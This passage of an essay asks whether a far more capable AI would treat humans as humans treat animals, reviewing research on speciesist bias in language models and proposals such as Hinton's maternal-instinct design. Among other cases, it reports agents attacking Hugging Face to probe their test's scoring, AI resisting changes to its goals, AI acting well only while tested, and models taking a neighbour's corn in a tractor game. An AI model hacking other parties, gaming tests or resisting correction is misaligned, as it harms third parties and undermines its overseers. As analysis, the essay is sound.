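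An open-ended aim, which more resources always help to achieve, therefore makes conflict far more attractive. A limited aim gives only partial protection, because an AI that greatly exceeded human capability might have a better than 99.9 per cent chance of taking the electricity. An AI that stops looking for improvements once its plan is good enough is safer.

AI systems need not have open-ended aims. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* points out that two equally smart entities could have completely different aims, or none, and might do nothing. But companies want agents that can work on long tasks, because idle machines don't make money. A company that told an agent to raise its profits as far as possible would be deliberately giving it an open-ended aim.

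Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues, according to Human Progress, that competition between companies and between armed forces already acts as a kind of natural selection on AI, which would make it selfish and eager to dominate, like other evolved creatures. Hinton likewise compares the race between AI companies with the competition that shaped human tribalism. If they're right, Zador and LeCun's point that AI never evolved won't stay true for long.

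I think Hendrycks is right that selection is happening but too quick to conclude that it favors selfish systems. Companies keep the systems that customers will pay for, and few customers would pay for one that was selfish towards them, just as dog breeders had little reason to breed animals as dangerous to people as wolves. The danger is greater where buyers can't tell how a system will behave, or where they want it to be ruthless towards somebody else, as an army might.

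### One incident in July

The clearest recent case of AI causing unintended harm while pursuing a task came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the test's automatic scoring worked. They apparently had no hostility toward Hugging Face.

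This fits the argument from instrumental goals, but it settles very little. The test required the agents to exploit software flaws, so breaking in was already close to their assignment. The roughly 700 agents shared a small number of underlying models and coordinated with each other, so, like the billions of chickens, they are closer to one observation than to hundreds. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. And an agent that wants a good score on a test may have no interest in anything that people need to live.

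Ajker Patrika, a Bengali-language news outlet, reports in its account of Hinton's interview with *The Guardian* that people are split over the incident. Some see a warning, while others accuse them of reading human qualities into systems that were only following instructions. The accusation does little to answer the warning, because if the agents attacked another company while only following instructions, that is the kind of harm that worries Omohundro and Bostrom.

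The incident also bears on Pinker's argument about safeguards, which has held up less well than his remarks on motive. He foresaw the worry that a machine might pursue one goal, such as gathering energy, at the expense of human safety, but answered that progress was slow enough for people to add safeguards as they went along. Ma reports that OpenAI disclosed more hacks in September 2026, some of which occurred after it had added safeguards in response to the July attack. People were learning from their mistakes, as Pinker expected, but the first safeguards they added didn't prevent further hacks.

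### Pets, mothers and babies

If the chicken comparison is rejected as anthropomorphic, optimistic comparisons deserve equal suspicion. Pinker finds it telling that so few technology prophets imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but without any wish to dominate. He may only have been mocking male imaginations, but taken literally, the suggestion fails by his own argument, since a machine has no more reason to develop along female lines than along male ones.

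The hope that AI would keep humans as beloved pets also assumes that AI would have human motives. People love dogs because humans are social mammals who respond to creatures that behave a little like children, and because humans have bred dogs to be pleasing. An AI without that history might feel little or no affection for humans.

The maternal instincts Hinton proposes for AI need a different answer, because he wants people to build them in and doesn't expect them to appear by themselves. According to madata.gr's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προτείνει «μητρικά ένστικτα» για την αποφυγή αφανισμού*, he told the Ai4 conference that smart AI systems would soon develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to gain more control. He argued that keeping such systems submissive wouldn't work, because they would find ways round the rules and could manipulate people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old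 with sweets. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, reports that a baby's influence over its mother is the only example Hinton can cite of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

He developed the idea at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife on 20 October 2026. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he told the audience to stop thinking of AIs as ridiculous assistants and to think of them as mothers. He also said that people deny chickens rights because people consider themselves more intelligent. Intelligence is probably more an excuse for denying animals rights than the cause, as the different ways people treat pigs and dogs suggest.

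LeCun expects something close to the arrangement that Hinton ridicules. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he predicts that AI will work like a staff of diligent research assistants, and that even if they solve problems better than we do, "we will still be their boss". People do manage employees cleverer than themselves, but a boss has bargaining power because he pays wages, which an AI doesn't need. LeCun's picture therefore depends on designers making AI obedient, much as Hinton's depends on designers making it loving.

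Nobody knows how to do what Hinton proposes. He admitted in the Ai4 speech that the technical means were unclear, and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable way to ensure that a superintelligent system would put human safety first. Hinton complained in the spring that hardly anyone was putting much effort into making AI care about people.

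Using a mother as the model has its own problems. A mother's love probably evolved because her children carry her genes, and it is very selective. She may adore her baby but not care about the chicken she feeds it. Designers would have to make humanity the object of the AI's love, and copying maternal feeling in general wouldn't do that. A baby also has quite limited control over its mother. It can get her out of bed at night, but she decides what it eats and where it lives. People under a motherly AI might be safe and happy but have very little say in their own affairs, and unlike babies, they would never outgrow their dependence.

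Hinton has a better answer to the objection that an AI able to rewrite its own code might delete its affection for people. He replies that a mother woken by crying may wish she could sleep, but wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows her baby would suffer. Omohundro made a similar point about goals in general. A system will usually resist changes to its goals, because its altered self would no longer pursue them. But this reasoning applies to bad goals as well as good ones. An AI that already cared about something else would have the same reason to stop anyone from adding a maternal instinct later, so its designers would have to get the instinct right before the system could resist them.

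Hinton's critics mostly attack other parts of his position. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted by Lichtenberg, says AI researchers are creating "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of actual beings, not beings themselves. This is a weak argument against the danger, because a program could take over a power grid without having any experiences. It is a stronger objection to the maternal proposal, because a system that had learned to write like a loving mother might not act like one when it mattered. Hinton has a similar worry, that an AI that noticed a test might behave well only until the test was over. He calls this the Volkswagen effect, after the carmaker that cheated on emissions tests.

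Ajker Patrika reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called all Hinton's predictions wrong and said that no science lay behind his 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction. Hinton answered that he wasn't predicting a particular event, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Huang has a point about the number, which Hinton himself has called a gut feeling. The bus analogy only works as a reply if the true risk is somewhere near 10 per cent.

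Hinton doesn't think that AI is like a person underneath. According to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), he joined 400 scientists in October 2026 in calling for a global body to contain AI. He was still using the phrase "alien beings" in November, when he spoke to Kennedy (2026) for *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. His comparison of AI to a mother is a proposal for how to design something alien, so it is less open to the charge of anthropomorphism than a comparison to a pet owner that assumes AI would develop such motives without being designed to have them.

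### Motives learned from people

Today's chatbots did not evolve by natural selection, but they learn from human writing and from people's ratings of their answers. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reports that LeCun expects AI to derive its goals and motivations from humans. He offers this as reassurance, but it weakens his argument from natural selection, because humans could pass on motives that selection gave them.

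Hinton has drawn the gloomier conclusion for years. He told *60 Minutes* in 2023 that AI would be good at manipulating people because it would have learned from every novel ever written and all of Machiavelli's books (Fortune, 2024). In 2026 he asked whether anyone would teach a child to read with the diaries of serial killers.

Knowing about a motive isn't the same as having it. Crime novelists know a great deal about murder. But a developer who trains a system to continue what people write, and then sets it to work as an agent, may get one that does what a person with the motive would do. The six motives are not equally likely to come across this way:

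- **Appetite** is the least likely. A system can describe hunger, but it has no body to feed. It could still learn that farming chickens is normal.
- **Disgust** could arrive as a set of judgements about which creatures are vermin, without any feeling of nausea.
- **Status** is all over human writing, and a system might copy the boasting and the flattery of superiors.
- **Affection** is also common in writing, and companies have a commercial reason to encourage it, because customers like a warm chatbot.
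- **The wish to avoid guilt** could survive as a talent for excuses. People have written at length about why their treatment of some group was acceptable, and a system could reproduce the reasoning without ever having felt the guilt.

In-group loyalty is the hardest motive to judge, because an AI could learn either of two preferences from the same human writing. That writing overwhelmingly puts humans first, so an AI that copied this preference exactly would also put humans first, and would be more dangerous to animals than to people. An AI that learned the more general habit of favouring one's own kind, and counted other AIs as its kind, would put AIs ahead of humans.

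## Whether AI systems learn human attitudes to animals

Soffes claims that AI picks up human attitudes to animals from human writing. Unlike the comparison tested so far, this claim proposes a cause. If a system had learned from people to treat weaker creatures as tools, it could apply what it had learned to humans, even if it had no appetite for meat and no goal that clashed with human interests.

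The claim has four steps:

1. AI systems reproduce human attitudes to animals.
2. From those attitudes they learn a general rule, that the more capable may use the less capable, and not the narrower rule that humans may use animals.
3. They count humans among the less capable.
4. The rule governs what they do as well as what they write.

Most of the research is about whether AI systems imitate human attitudes to animals, and it mostly supports the claim that they do. Evidence that they learn a general rule, that beings with lesser abilities matter less, is limited and mixed. Nobody has shown that an AI system ranks humans as lesser beings because of their abilities, or acts on such a ranking.

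### Dogs, pigs and chatbots

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to predict the next word in vast amounts of human writing, so they have probably picked up how people talk about animals. Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues (2022), in *Speciesist bias in AI*, asked GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, what various animals were good for. It listed companionship, hunting, herding and protection for dogs, and pork, bacon, ham and sausages for pigs. They also tested Delphi, a system built to give moral judgements. Delphi labelled killing a dog wrong, even where the culture accepts it, and killing a pig okay. It labelled killing a pig on the street "cruel", however, so it seems to have learned where people expect pigs to be killed.

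Ghose, Tse and colleagues (2024), in *The Case for Animal-Friendly AI*, put 24 questions about each of 17 animals to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 0 to 100 for how much they considered the animal's own point of view. Both models gave some species more consideration than others. When the models had to answer as someone who values animals only for their usefulness to people, their answers about pigs, cows, chickens and shrimp averaged between 2 and 4, while those about dogs averaged 51. Because GPT-4 did the scoring, its own attitudes may have affected the results, which Ghose and colleagues offer as a trial of the method, not as findings.

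Newer chatbots give animals more consideration than older ones did. *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals* (Nautilus, 2025), by the philosopher Peter Singer and his co-authors, reports that when GPT-4 was asked in 2023 about the ethics of a farmer poisoning his neighbour's farm, it usually discussed the harm to the neighbour and left out the animals, unless they were cats or dogs. When asked about a fish farm in November 2025, ChatGPT included the suffering and death of the fish in its answer. The article also reports that GPT-5.1, asked for the world's ten most pressing ethical issues, listed animal welfare in 6 of 10 runs, though never in the top three. Ten runs is a small sample, but most people probably wouldn't list animal welfare at all, so the model may give it more weight here than the writing it was trained on does. Chatbots will still give a recipe for almost any animal except a cat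 or a dog.

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of stated attitudes. It uses 1,003 statements, written with help from a chatbot, in which somebody enjoys a leather jacket, a pheasant shoot or goose liver. Seventeen models recognised 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist on average but judged only 34 per cent morally wrong. They condemned fur most often (49 per cent) and meat least often (28 per cent), which roughly matches Western opinion. When four models had to continue a sentence about killing or eating a pig, cow or chicken, they went along with it 59 per cent of the time, but they refused 95 per cent of the time when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin.

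Jotautaitė and colleagues didn't put the 1,003 statements to people, so it is unknown whether people would condemn more or less than 34 per cent of them. They do have a human comparison for a standard questionnaire on speciesism, scored from 1 to 7. American adults average about 3.6, and the seven models ranged from 1.8 to 3.3. The questionnaire was probably in the models' training data, so they may have just given the answers that sound decent.

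A model's answers to direct questions may be poor evidence of how it acts. Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?*, object that benchmarks ask explicit questions one at a time, while in ordinary use animal welfare is at stake without anyone mentioning it. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, therefore tested ten models as travel agents. A customer might ask for an authentic Sevillian spectacle, with options that include a bullfight and a flamenco show. Picking at random would avoid exploiting animals 65 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 19 per cent of the time.

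Those scores look worse than they are, because the researchers wrote the harmful option to match the customer's request best, so a model could book the bullfight simply by following the request. The differences between activities are more informative. Across the ten models, agents avoided the harmful choice 83 per cent of the time when the customer wanted to swim with dolphins in Hawaii, but only 1 per cent of the time when the request pointed to a marine park in Orlando. They did better on activities whose cruelty gets more attention in news stories, web searches and Wikipedia (a rank correlation of 0.58 over thirteen scenarios), as one would expect if they had learned which practices people complain about.

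### Rules that fit the same writing

Almost everything people have written about animals fits several rules equally well, because the writers belong to the species they favour and that species is also the cleverest one around. The rules come apart only in unusual cases:

| Rule a system might learn | Human or pig? | Human or equally capable chimpanzee? | Human or far more capable AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
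| Humans come first | Human | Human | Human |
| The more capable come first | Human | Neither | AI |
| My own kind comes first (learned by an AI) | Neither | Neither | AI |

An AI that simply imitated human writing would put humans first. The worry about how AI would treat people holds only if a system learns one of the other two rules, from text that hardly ever separates them from the first.

Jotautaitė and colleagues tested whether seven models favour humans over chimpanzees. They asked each model which of two dying patients should get the only dose of a medicine, and gave each patient's species and mental capacity. American volunteers had favoured the human over the chimpanzee in every such pairing. All seven models declined to prefer either when the two had equal capacities, and five chose the chimpanzee when it was the more capable. The models also preferred a more capable human to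 a less capable one far more strongly than the volunteers did.

This is the best evidence that models have learned the capability rule. The rule also fits another result from Jotautaitė and colleagues, in which models nearly always saved one person from a sinking boat ahead of 100 dogs or pigs, since either rule would favor people. But the researchers call their reading provisional. The descriptions emphasized mental capacity, and models might give the same weight to a plainly irrelevant trait if the descriptions emphasized that instead. Choosing whom to rescue also differs from deciding whom one may use. A doctor with one ventilator may give it to the patient who is more likely to recover, without thinking that she may take the other patient's kidneys.

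Other results fit neither rule. The seventeen models condemned 69 per cent of the statements about using rabbits but only 27 per cent of those about sheep, and few people would attribute that difference to rabbits being more intelligent. In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models drove tractors in a computer game about harvesting corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go round it, which usually used two units from a tank of about 200. Every model killed wild animals more often than farm animals, by between 0.6 and 24.5 percentage points, and every model killed boars more often than pigs. A pig is a domesticated boar, so the animals' capabilities can't account for much of the difference. The researchers suspect that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property.

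Farm animals fared worse than other animals when models continued sentences, but better than wild animals in the tractor game. A system that ranked beings by capability wouldn't reverse its ranking when the setting changed, but one that had learned human customs might, since people eat pigs and also swerve to avoid a neighbour's pig.

The capability rule has two versions. The first permits the use of beings that lack a particular capacity, and writers who defend the use of animals have usually relied on it, saying that animals lack something such as reason, language or a soul. Humans would still have reason and language however capable an AI became, so a system that learned this version would have no grounds for using them. The second version threatens people because it lets any being use another that is less capable than itself. Most people reject it when it is applied to humans, because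 it would let clever people use slow ones. But Aristotle thought that some people were natural slaves because they reasoned poorly, and defenders of slavery in the American South made similar arguments. Training a system on all human writing would expose it to these arguments and to the much larger literature that condemns them.

### Attitudes that spread

A system might also learn a disregard for animals that spreads to people, even if it learns no general rule. Training on one subject can change behaviour on others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes models that learned to write insecure code or give bad advice and then behaved badly in unrelated conversations. Training on a small number of correct examples suppressed this, even when the examples came from a different subject. The researchers warn that other kinds of bad behaviour may be harder to suppress.

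The idea that attitudes to animals spill over to people is an old one. Kant thought cruelty to animals was wrong because it dulls compassion for other humans. Hagendorff and colleagues cite studies in which people who like social hierarchies tend to be more prejudiced against other ethnic groups and animals. If these prejudices often appear in the same people's writing, a language model could learn to associate them.

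Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, came closest to testing this. They took Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, and further trained one copy on a few thousand computer-written documents that favoured animal welfare and never mentioned people. For comparison, they trained another copy on documents about dense cities. They then gave both copies fifteen questions, mostly about compassion for humans. The copy trained on the animal documents scored higher (p = 0.007, meaning a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the training made no difference). The gap remained after they trained both copies on ordinary instructions.

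So an attitude to animals can spread to humans, at least in one small model. The documents may have made this easier because, by design, they repeat phrases such as "sentient beings", which covers people without naming them. More importantly, the experiment tested only kindness. Brazilek and Tidmarsh didn't train a model on documents that defend harsh treatment of animals and then check how it treated people, which is the experiment needed to test Soffes's claim. The result might not simply reverse, because human disregard for farm animals mostly shows up in writing as silence. Recipes and price reports never raise the question of how animals should be treated, so they give a model very little to generalise about the weak.

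### Where an AI would rank humans

The third step needs evidence, even though the AI in the argument is assumed to be far more capable than people and would presumably notice this. An AI could notice that people are worse at mathematics without classing them as beings it may use, and no study shows a model classing people that way.

The nearest result comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), whose researchers worked out how many units of one thing a model treats as equal to a unit of another. From a model's answers they fitted a curve for each thing, of the form:

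U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the number of lives, for example, and U is the value the model seems to put on them. By this method, GPT-4o valued the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans. It also valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States.

The logarithm makes such results look more dramatic than the answers behind them. Suppose a is 1 for two countries and b is higher by 0.7 for one of them. One life there then equals e^0.7, or about two, lives in the other country. If the difference in b were 2.1, three times as large, the exchange rate would be about eight to one, four times as large. GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities can't come from a view about which people are more capable, so its preference for AI agents doesn't have to come from a view about capability either.

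An AI that faithfully imitated human attitudes would instead rank harm to itself below harm to humans or animals. *MoralityGym* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, draws on research in moral psychology to rank the harms an agent should avoid, with harm to humans first, then harm to animals, then harm to robots. People mostly see damage to a robot as a loss to its owner.

A system might instead copy people's reasoning about animals without copying their ranking of humans above animals. It could reason that, since people used animals when they were the superior party, it is entitled to use people now that it is superior. Language models are good at carrying a pattern from one case to another, and Hinton, Harari and many others have already written this one down. The text about AI that a model is trained on can affect its behaviour. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026)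 cites an experiment in which text about well-behaved AI cut a model's score for misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 per cent, although later training weakened the effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that, in the same line of work, text about badly behaved AI had the opposite effect. Enough warnings that AI will treat people like cattle could therefore make that outcome slightly more likely.

But a system that reasons from precedent could also draw on Singer's argument that humans are wrong to treat animals as they do, or on many centuries of writing about what the strong owe the weak. Which precedent it followed would depend on its existing values. Human treatment of animals might then give it an excuse for harming people, but the motive would have to come from elsewhere, such as the instrumental goals that worry Omohundro and Bostrom.

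### Tractors and toy robots

The tractor game is also the best evidence on whether models act on the attitudes they learn. In one version, the models were told that their score would depend on the harvest, teamwork and their morality, which was not defined. GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4 per cent of the animals it met and GPT-4o mini over 98.8 per cent. All nine models avoided the rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they could use the controls. Terra also harvested more corn than any other model, so sparing the animals did not reduce its harvest much.

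Then the researchers removed morality from the briefing. The six reasoning models that could be compared across both versions drove over between 85 and 100 per cent of the animals. Claude Haiku 4.5 had called a pig a living creature in the first version, but in the second it reasoned that a pig was "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". Even with morality in the briefing, small changes made models drive over more animals. Adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from about 3 to 18 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from about 4 to 39 per cent. Switching off Haiku's reasoning raised its rate from 4.5 to 94.3 per cent.

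These models can express several attitudes to animals, depending largely on their instructions, and don't seem to have a settled rule, kind or harsh. The travel agents' bookings also varied with their instructions. When the instructions described a company with ethical values, without telling the agent what to book, the share of bookings that avoided exploitation rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

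This finding is a reason to doubt that a good attitude, once learned, will hold. It also weakens the idea that the harm comes from human attitudes to animals in particular. In the tractor game, every model also took corn from a neighbour's field, and seven of the nine took more than half of it. Asking the models to act morally made no significant difference to the theft. The neighbour is human, so the models weren't applying an attitude to animals when they took the corn. They seem to have disregarded whatever the instructions didn't draw their attention to, though they may also have thought they were allowed to harvest the neighbour's field, since it was on the list of places to harvest. No version of the game tests whether the models would drive the tractor into a person.

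Attitudes can also fade with further training. Seawell and colleagues started with a model that Brazilek and Tidmarsh's method had made more compassionate to animals. It scored 60 per cent on a test of moral reasoning about animals. After training on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, its score fell to 36 per cent. When it was trained on 5,000 examples of computer code instead, it scored 65 per cent, too close to the original score to count as a change. Developers train chatbots heavily on helpfulness, so a compassionate attitude may not last into the finished product. The experiment did not test whether a callous attitude would fade in the same way.

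A more direct test would put a capable AI in charge of weaker agents and observe how it treats them. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) proposes one, called the Shepherd Test. In the paper's example, a household robot shares a home with a cleaning robot that gets stuck, a toy robot that breaks down and a simulated pet that needs charging. The household robot's reward depends only on how well the household runs. Observers record whether it helps the others, controls them or sacrifices them, and whether it can justify what it did. The paper presents the test as a concept and reports no trial of it. The tractor game has a similar design, with a capable agent, creatures it can harm and a score that doesn't depend on how they fare.

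The test gives an AI four scores between 0 and 1, for using the weaker agents, controlling them, caring for them and preserving itself. To pass, the AI must score far above 0.5 on use, control and self-preservation, while its score for care must fall between two limits. This pass mark is odd, because it measures how closely an AI's conduct resembles that of humans towards animals, and a robot that was simply kind to the toy would fail. Bouneffouf and colleagues also write that an AI that passed would avoid domesticating humans, which is hard to reconcile with the high control score it needs. If a robot did pass, the source of its behaviour would still be unclear. It might have learned from human writing how to treat inferiors, or it might have ignored the toy because its reward counted only the state of the house.

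## Which animals, and why animals at all

Premise 4 is that no other relation between a stronger and a weaker party is a better guide to how AI would treat humans. People who warn about AI by pointing to how humans treat chickens seldom defend this premise. They would have reached a different forecast if they had chosen a guide dog, a baby or a colony, as Barnett showed when he replaced Cotra's chimpanzee with a golden retriever.

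### An Englishman in Madeira

The logician John Venn described this kind of choice in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. In his example, living in Madeira harms nine Englishmen out of ten but benefits nine consumptives (people with tuberculosis) out of ten. John Smith is a consumptive Englishman. His chance of benefiting from a move there is 10 per cent if his doctor classes him as an Englishman and 90 per cent if as a consumptive. Both figures can be correct, so the doctor can't choose between them by counting more carefully.

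The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised forecasters to use the narrowest class for which they have reliable figures, which here means consumptive Englishmen. If nobody has those figures, he thought, the doctor should collect some before drawing any conclusion. For AI, the narrowest class would be something like minds far more capable than the people who built them. That class has no members yet, so nobody can collect figures on it.

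Reichenbach defined probability as frequency, but Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem also affects the other main accounts of probability. He proposes treating every probability as conditional, so "the chance that John Smith benefits" is incomplete until we add a condition such as "given that he is a consumptive" or "given that he is an Englishman".

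*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, such as an insurer with millions of customers, but can't solve it for any one individual. A forecast of how the first vastly more capable AI will behave concerns a single case, so these tools can't solve the problem there.

The choice of class matters just as much with animals. Farms hold about 34 billion land animals at any moment, and about a billion dogs and cats live in people's homes, so pets make up about 3% of the two groups combined.

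- Among all of these animals, it is 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent.
- Among mammals, it is about 17 per cent, because farms hold only about 5 billion cattle, sheep, goats and pigs.
- Among mammals that hunt, it is well over 90 per cent, because the only others are mink, foxes and the like on fur farms and some dogs raised for meat.

Humans are animals, mammals and hunters, so a speaker could defend any of the three figures as the one that applies to them.

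### Seven ways to treat an animal

"How humans treat animals" covers at least seven classes. The numbers are rough.

| Class | Numbers | Typical treatment | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed animals | Over 80 billion land animals killed a year | Close confinement and early slaughter | Demand for meat, eggs and milk, and competition on price |
| Pets | About a billion dogs and cats in homes | Food, shelter and medical care, with the owner deciding nearly everything | Affection |
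| Working animals | Perhaps 200 million horses, donkeys, oxen and others | Food for as long as they can work, and often too much work | Need for their labour |
| Laboratory animals | Nearly 200 million a year | Experiments, usually followed by killing | Need for knowledge, and reluctance to experiment on people |
| Pests | Uncounted | Poison and traps | They eat stored food, spread disease and disgust people |
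| Wild animals | Trillions of fish alone | Nothing at all, until people want their land or their flesh | Demand for land, timber and fish |
| Protected species | More than 6,000 species under the main treaty on wildlife trade | Reserves and limits on hunting and trade | Admiration, and fear of losing them for good |

Counting individual animals doesn't give a typical case of how humans treat them. The most common animals are tiny worms in the soil and the seabed, and no human has ever done anything to most of them, good or bad. Among the animals that people kill on purpose, fish caught at sea are probably the most numerous, at a trillion or more a year, far ahead of chickens. Nobody uses the treatment of anchovies to warn about AI, although anchovies are more typical than chickens by that count.

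The European rabbit belongs in nearly every row of the table. People keep it as a pet, raise it for meat, hunt it and test drugs on it. In Australia, where settlers introduced it, the government released a virus in 1950 that cut a population of perhaps 600 million to about 100 million in two years. In Spain and Portugal, where it is native but now scarce, conservationists breed and release it, partly to feed the endangered Iberian lynx. The rabbit's treatment varies with what people want from it, since its abilities are the same on a child's lap as in a laboratory. With pigs and dogs, someone could instead attribute the different treatment to some difference between the two animals.

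Treatment also varies within rows. A guide dog and a donkey that hauls bricks are both working animals, but the dog lives with somebody who loves it. Jones (2026), in *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, divides pets in a similar way and asks which life people would choose under AI. Dogs get everything they need but give up making their own decisions. Cats accept the food but can leave through the flap and hunt at night. A reptile has choices inside an enclosure that somebody designed, a parrot is safe in a cage too small for its abilities, and a fish stays healthy only while its owner is kind and competent. All five owners may be equally fond of their pets, but the pets differ in how much they can do without permission.

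### Kind owners

Pets fare better than any other class in the table whose lives people control, so optimists often mention them. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said in 1970 that once computers had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said in 2015 that people would want to be the family pet. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that people shouldn't want this, however kind the owner.

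He relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, which belongs to a tradition called republicanism. Pettit thinks it is too weak to say, as most people would, that you are free if nobody stops you from doing what you want, because a slave whose master happens never to interfere would then count as free. For Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. A tax office interferes a great deal, but citizens can challenge its decisions and ultimately vote out the government, so its power need not be domination.

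Sparrow then considers ways an AI might be friendly. It might interfere only for people's own good, but it would still be a dictator, however benevolent. It might ask people what they want and do that, but nothing would make it keep asking, since writers on superintelligence assume that people couldn't overrule it. Its designers might ensure that it never wanted to harm anyone, but people would still be unfree because it could harm them if it did want to. Only an AI that was unable to act against human interests would leave people free. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build one, and adds that if its fixed idea of human interests turned out to be mistaken, people would be unable to change it.

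Sparrow expects that people under such an AI would also behave like pets, pandering to it in case its mood changed, just as dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them. He thinks many women and employees will recognise this behaviour from living or working under somebody who could hurt them on a whim.

If Sparrow is right, even the most favorable animal comparison, the pet, describes a loss, and that loss may be bigger for people than for dogs. A dog doesn't seem to mind that someone else decides where it will live in five years, because it doesn't plan that far ahead. People do, and their plans are worth less if they need a superior's permission to carry them out. But Sparrow's argument is about how good the pet's position is and doesn't change how likely people are to end up in it, so a forecaster could accept the argument and still expect a kind AI.

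Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that being dominated might not be so bad. He explains the stakes with an analogy to flying. People board planes even though a few crash, because the best outcome is a safe arrival. If the best outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few terrible days, people would stay at home whatever the odds. On Sparrow's argument, superintelligent AI is like the second flight, because even the best outcome is bad.

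Luck points out that all of Sparrow's objections to a friendly AI also apply to God. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could vote him out. So anyone who would like God to exist has to reject some step in Sparrow's argument. Luck suggests rejecting the idea that people should want complete freedom. He imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. This future would plainly be better with an AI that can act against human interests, and would stop the destruction, than with one that can't. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who thinks parents have to dominate their children to some degree, because removing that power would deprive the children of the intimate care they need.

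The story about the aliens shows that somebody should be able to stop humanity from committing an atrocity. Pettit's account allows for that, since a court can overrule a majority and still answer to the public in the long run. But people couldn't hold a superintelligent AI to account in this way, whatever it did. The parents are a better example, though their power has limits that the AI's would lack. Relatives and courts can step in, and the children grow up. Luck himself says that children are vulnerable in ways that justify treating them differently from adults.

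Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, call Luck's approach highly problematic if people understand how such an AI works and even more so if they don't. Not understanding it would matter because Luck accepts domination only by an agent that interferes for the right reasons. He isn't confident that a friendly AI would be such an agent, and people who couldn't follow its reasons would have no way to find out.

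### Babies and colonies

Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, searches the ethics literature for relations that might serve as partial precedents for the one between humans and artificial superintelligence (ASI). Besides humans and animals, he finds three: parents and children, humans and extraterrestrials, and ordinary and biologically enhanced people.

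This list is useful for moral philosophers but poor for forecasters. The relations with extraterrestrials and superhumans have no track record, because nobody has met either. The literature on the other two relations mostly covers what the strong owe the weak, which often differs from how the strong have treated them. The list also leaves out the best-documented relations between humans, such as those between colonisers and the colonised and between governments and their citizens.

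A newborn baby can't feed itself, move away or threaten anyone, and for its first months a pig can solve problems that it can't. Most parents nevertheless exhaust themselves looking after it. So a huge capability gap doesn't by itself lead to bad treatment. Pet dogs also show this, but babies are a more striking example because caring for them takes much more effort.

The baby has several protections that people under an AI might lack. Parents evolved a strong attachment to their own children. Every adult was once a baby. Other adults, who are just as capable as the parents, can take the child away from a cruel home. For people under an AI, the equivalent of this last protection would be other AI systems that were strong enough to stop a harmful one and cared enough to do it.

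General goodwill can't replace a parent. From 1756 to 1760 the London Foundling Hospital, a charity, had to accept every baby left there. It took in nearly 15,000, and about two thirds died. Many London babies died at home in those years too, and the hospital had neither modern medicine nor enough wet nurses. But the results were dreadful even though nobody ran it for profit or disliked the children.

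The frail old are a harder test, since their carers can't expect anything in return and evolution has probably done less to make caring for them automatic. Most societies look after them, though less reliably than babies. The World Health Organization estimates that about one in six people over 60 who live in the community are abused in some way each year. Even well-meant care can turn into control. Jones describes sensors that help old people stay in their own homes by tracking their movements, detecting falls and alerting somebody when a routine changes. He observes that these systems serve the families' peace of mind as much as the people being watched. In a project at Swansea University, his colleagues instead gave the data back to the residents as heat maps, objects and stories, so that they could interpret it themselves.

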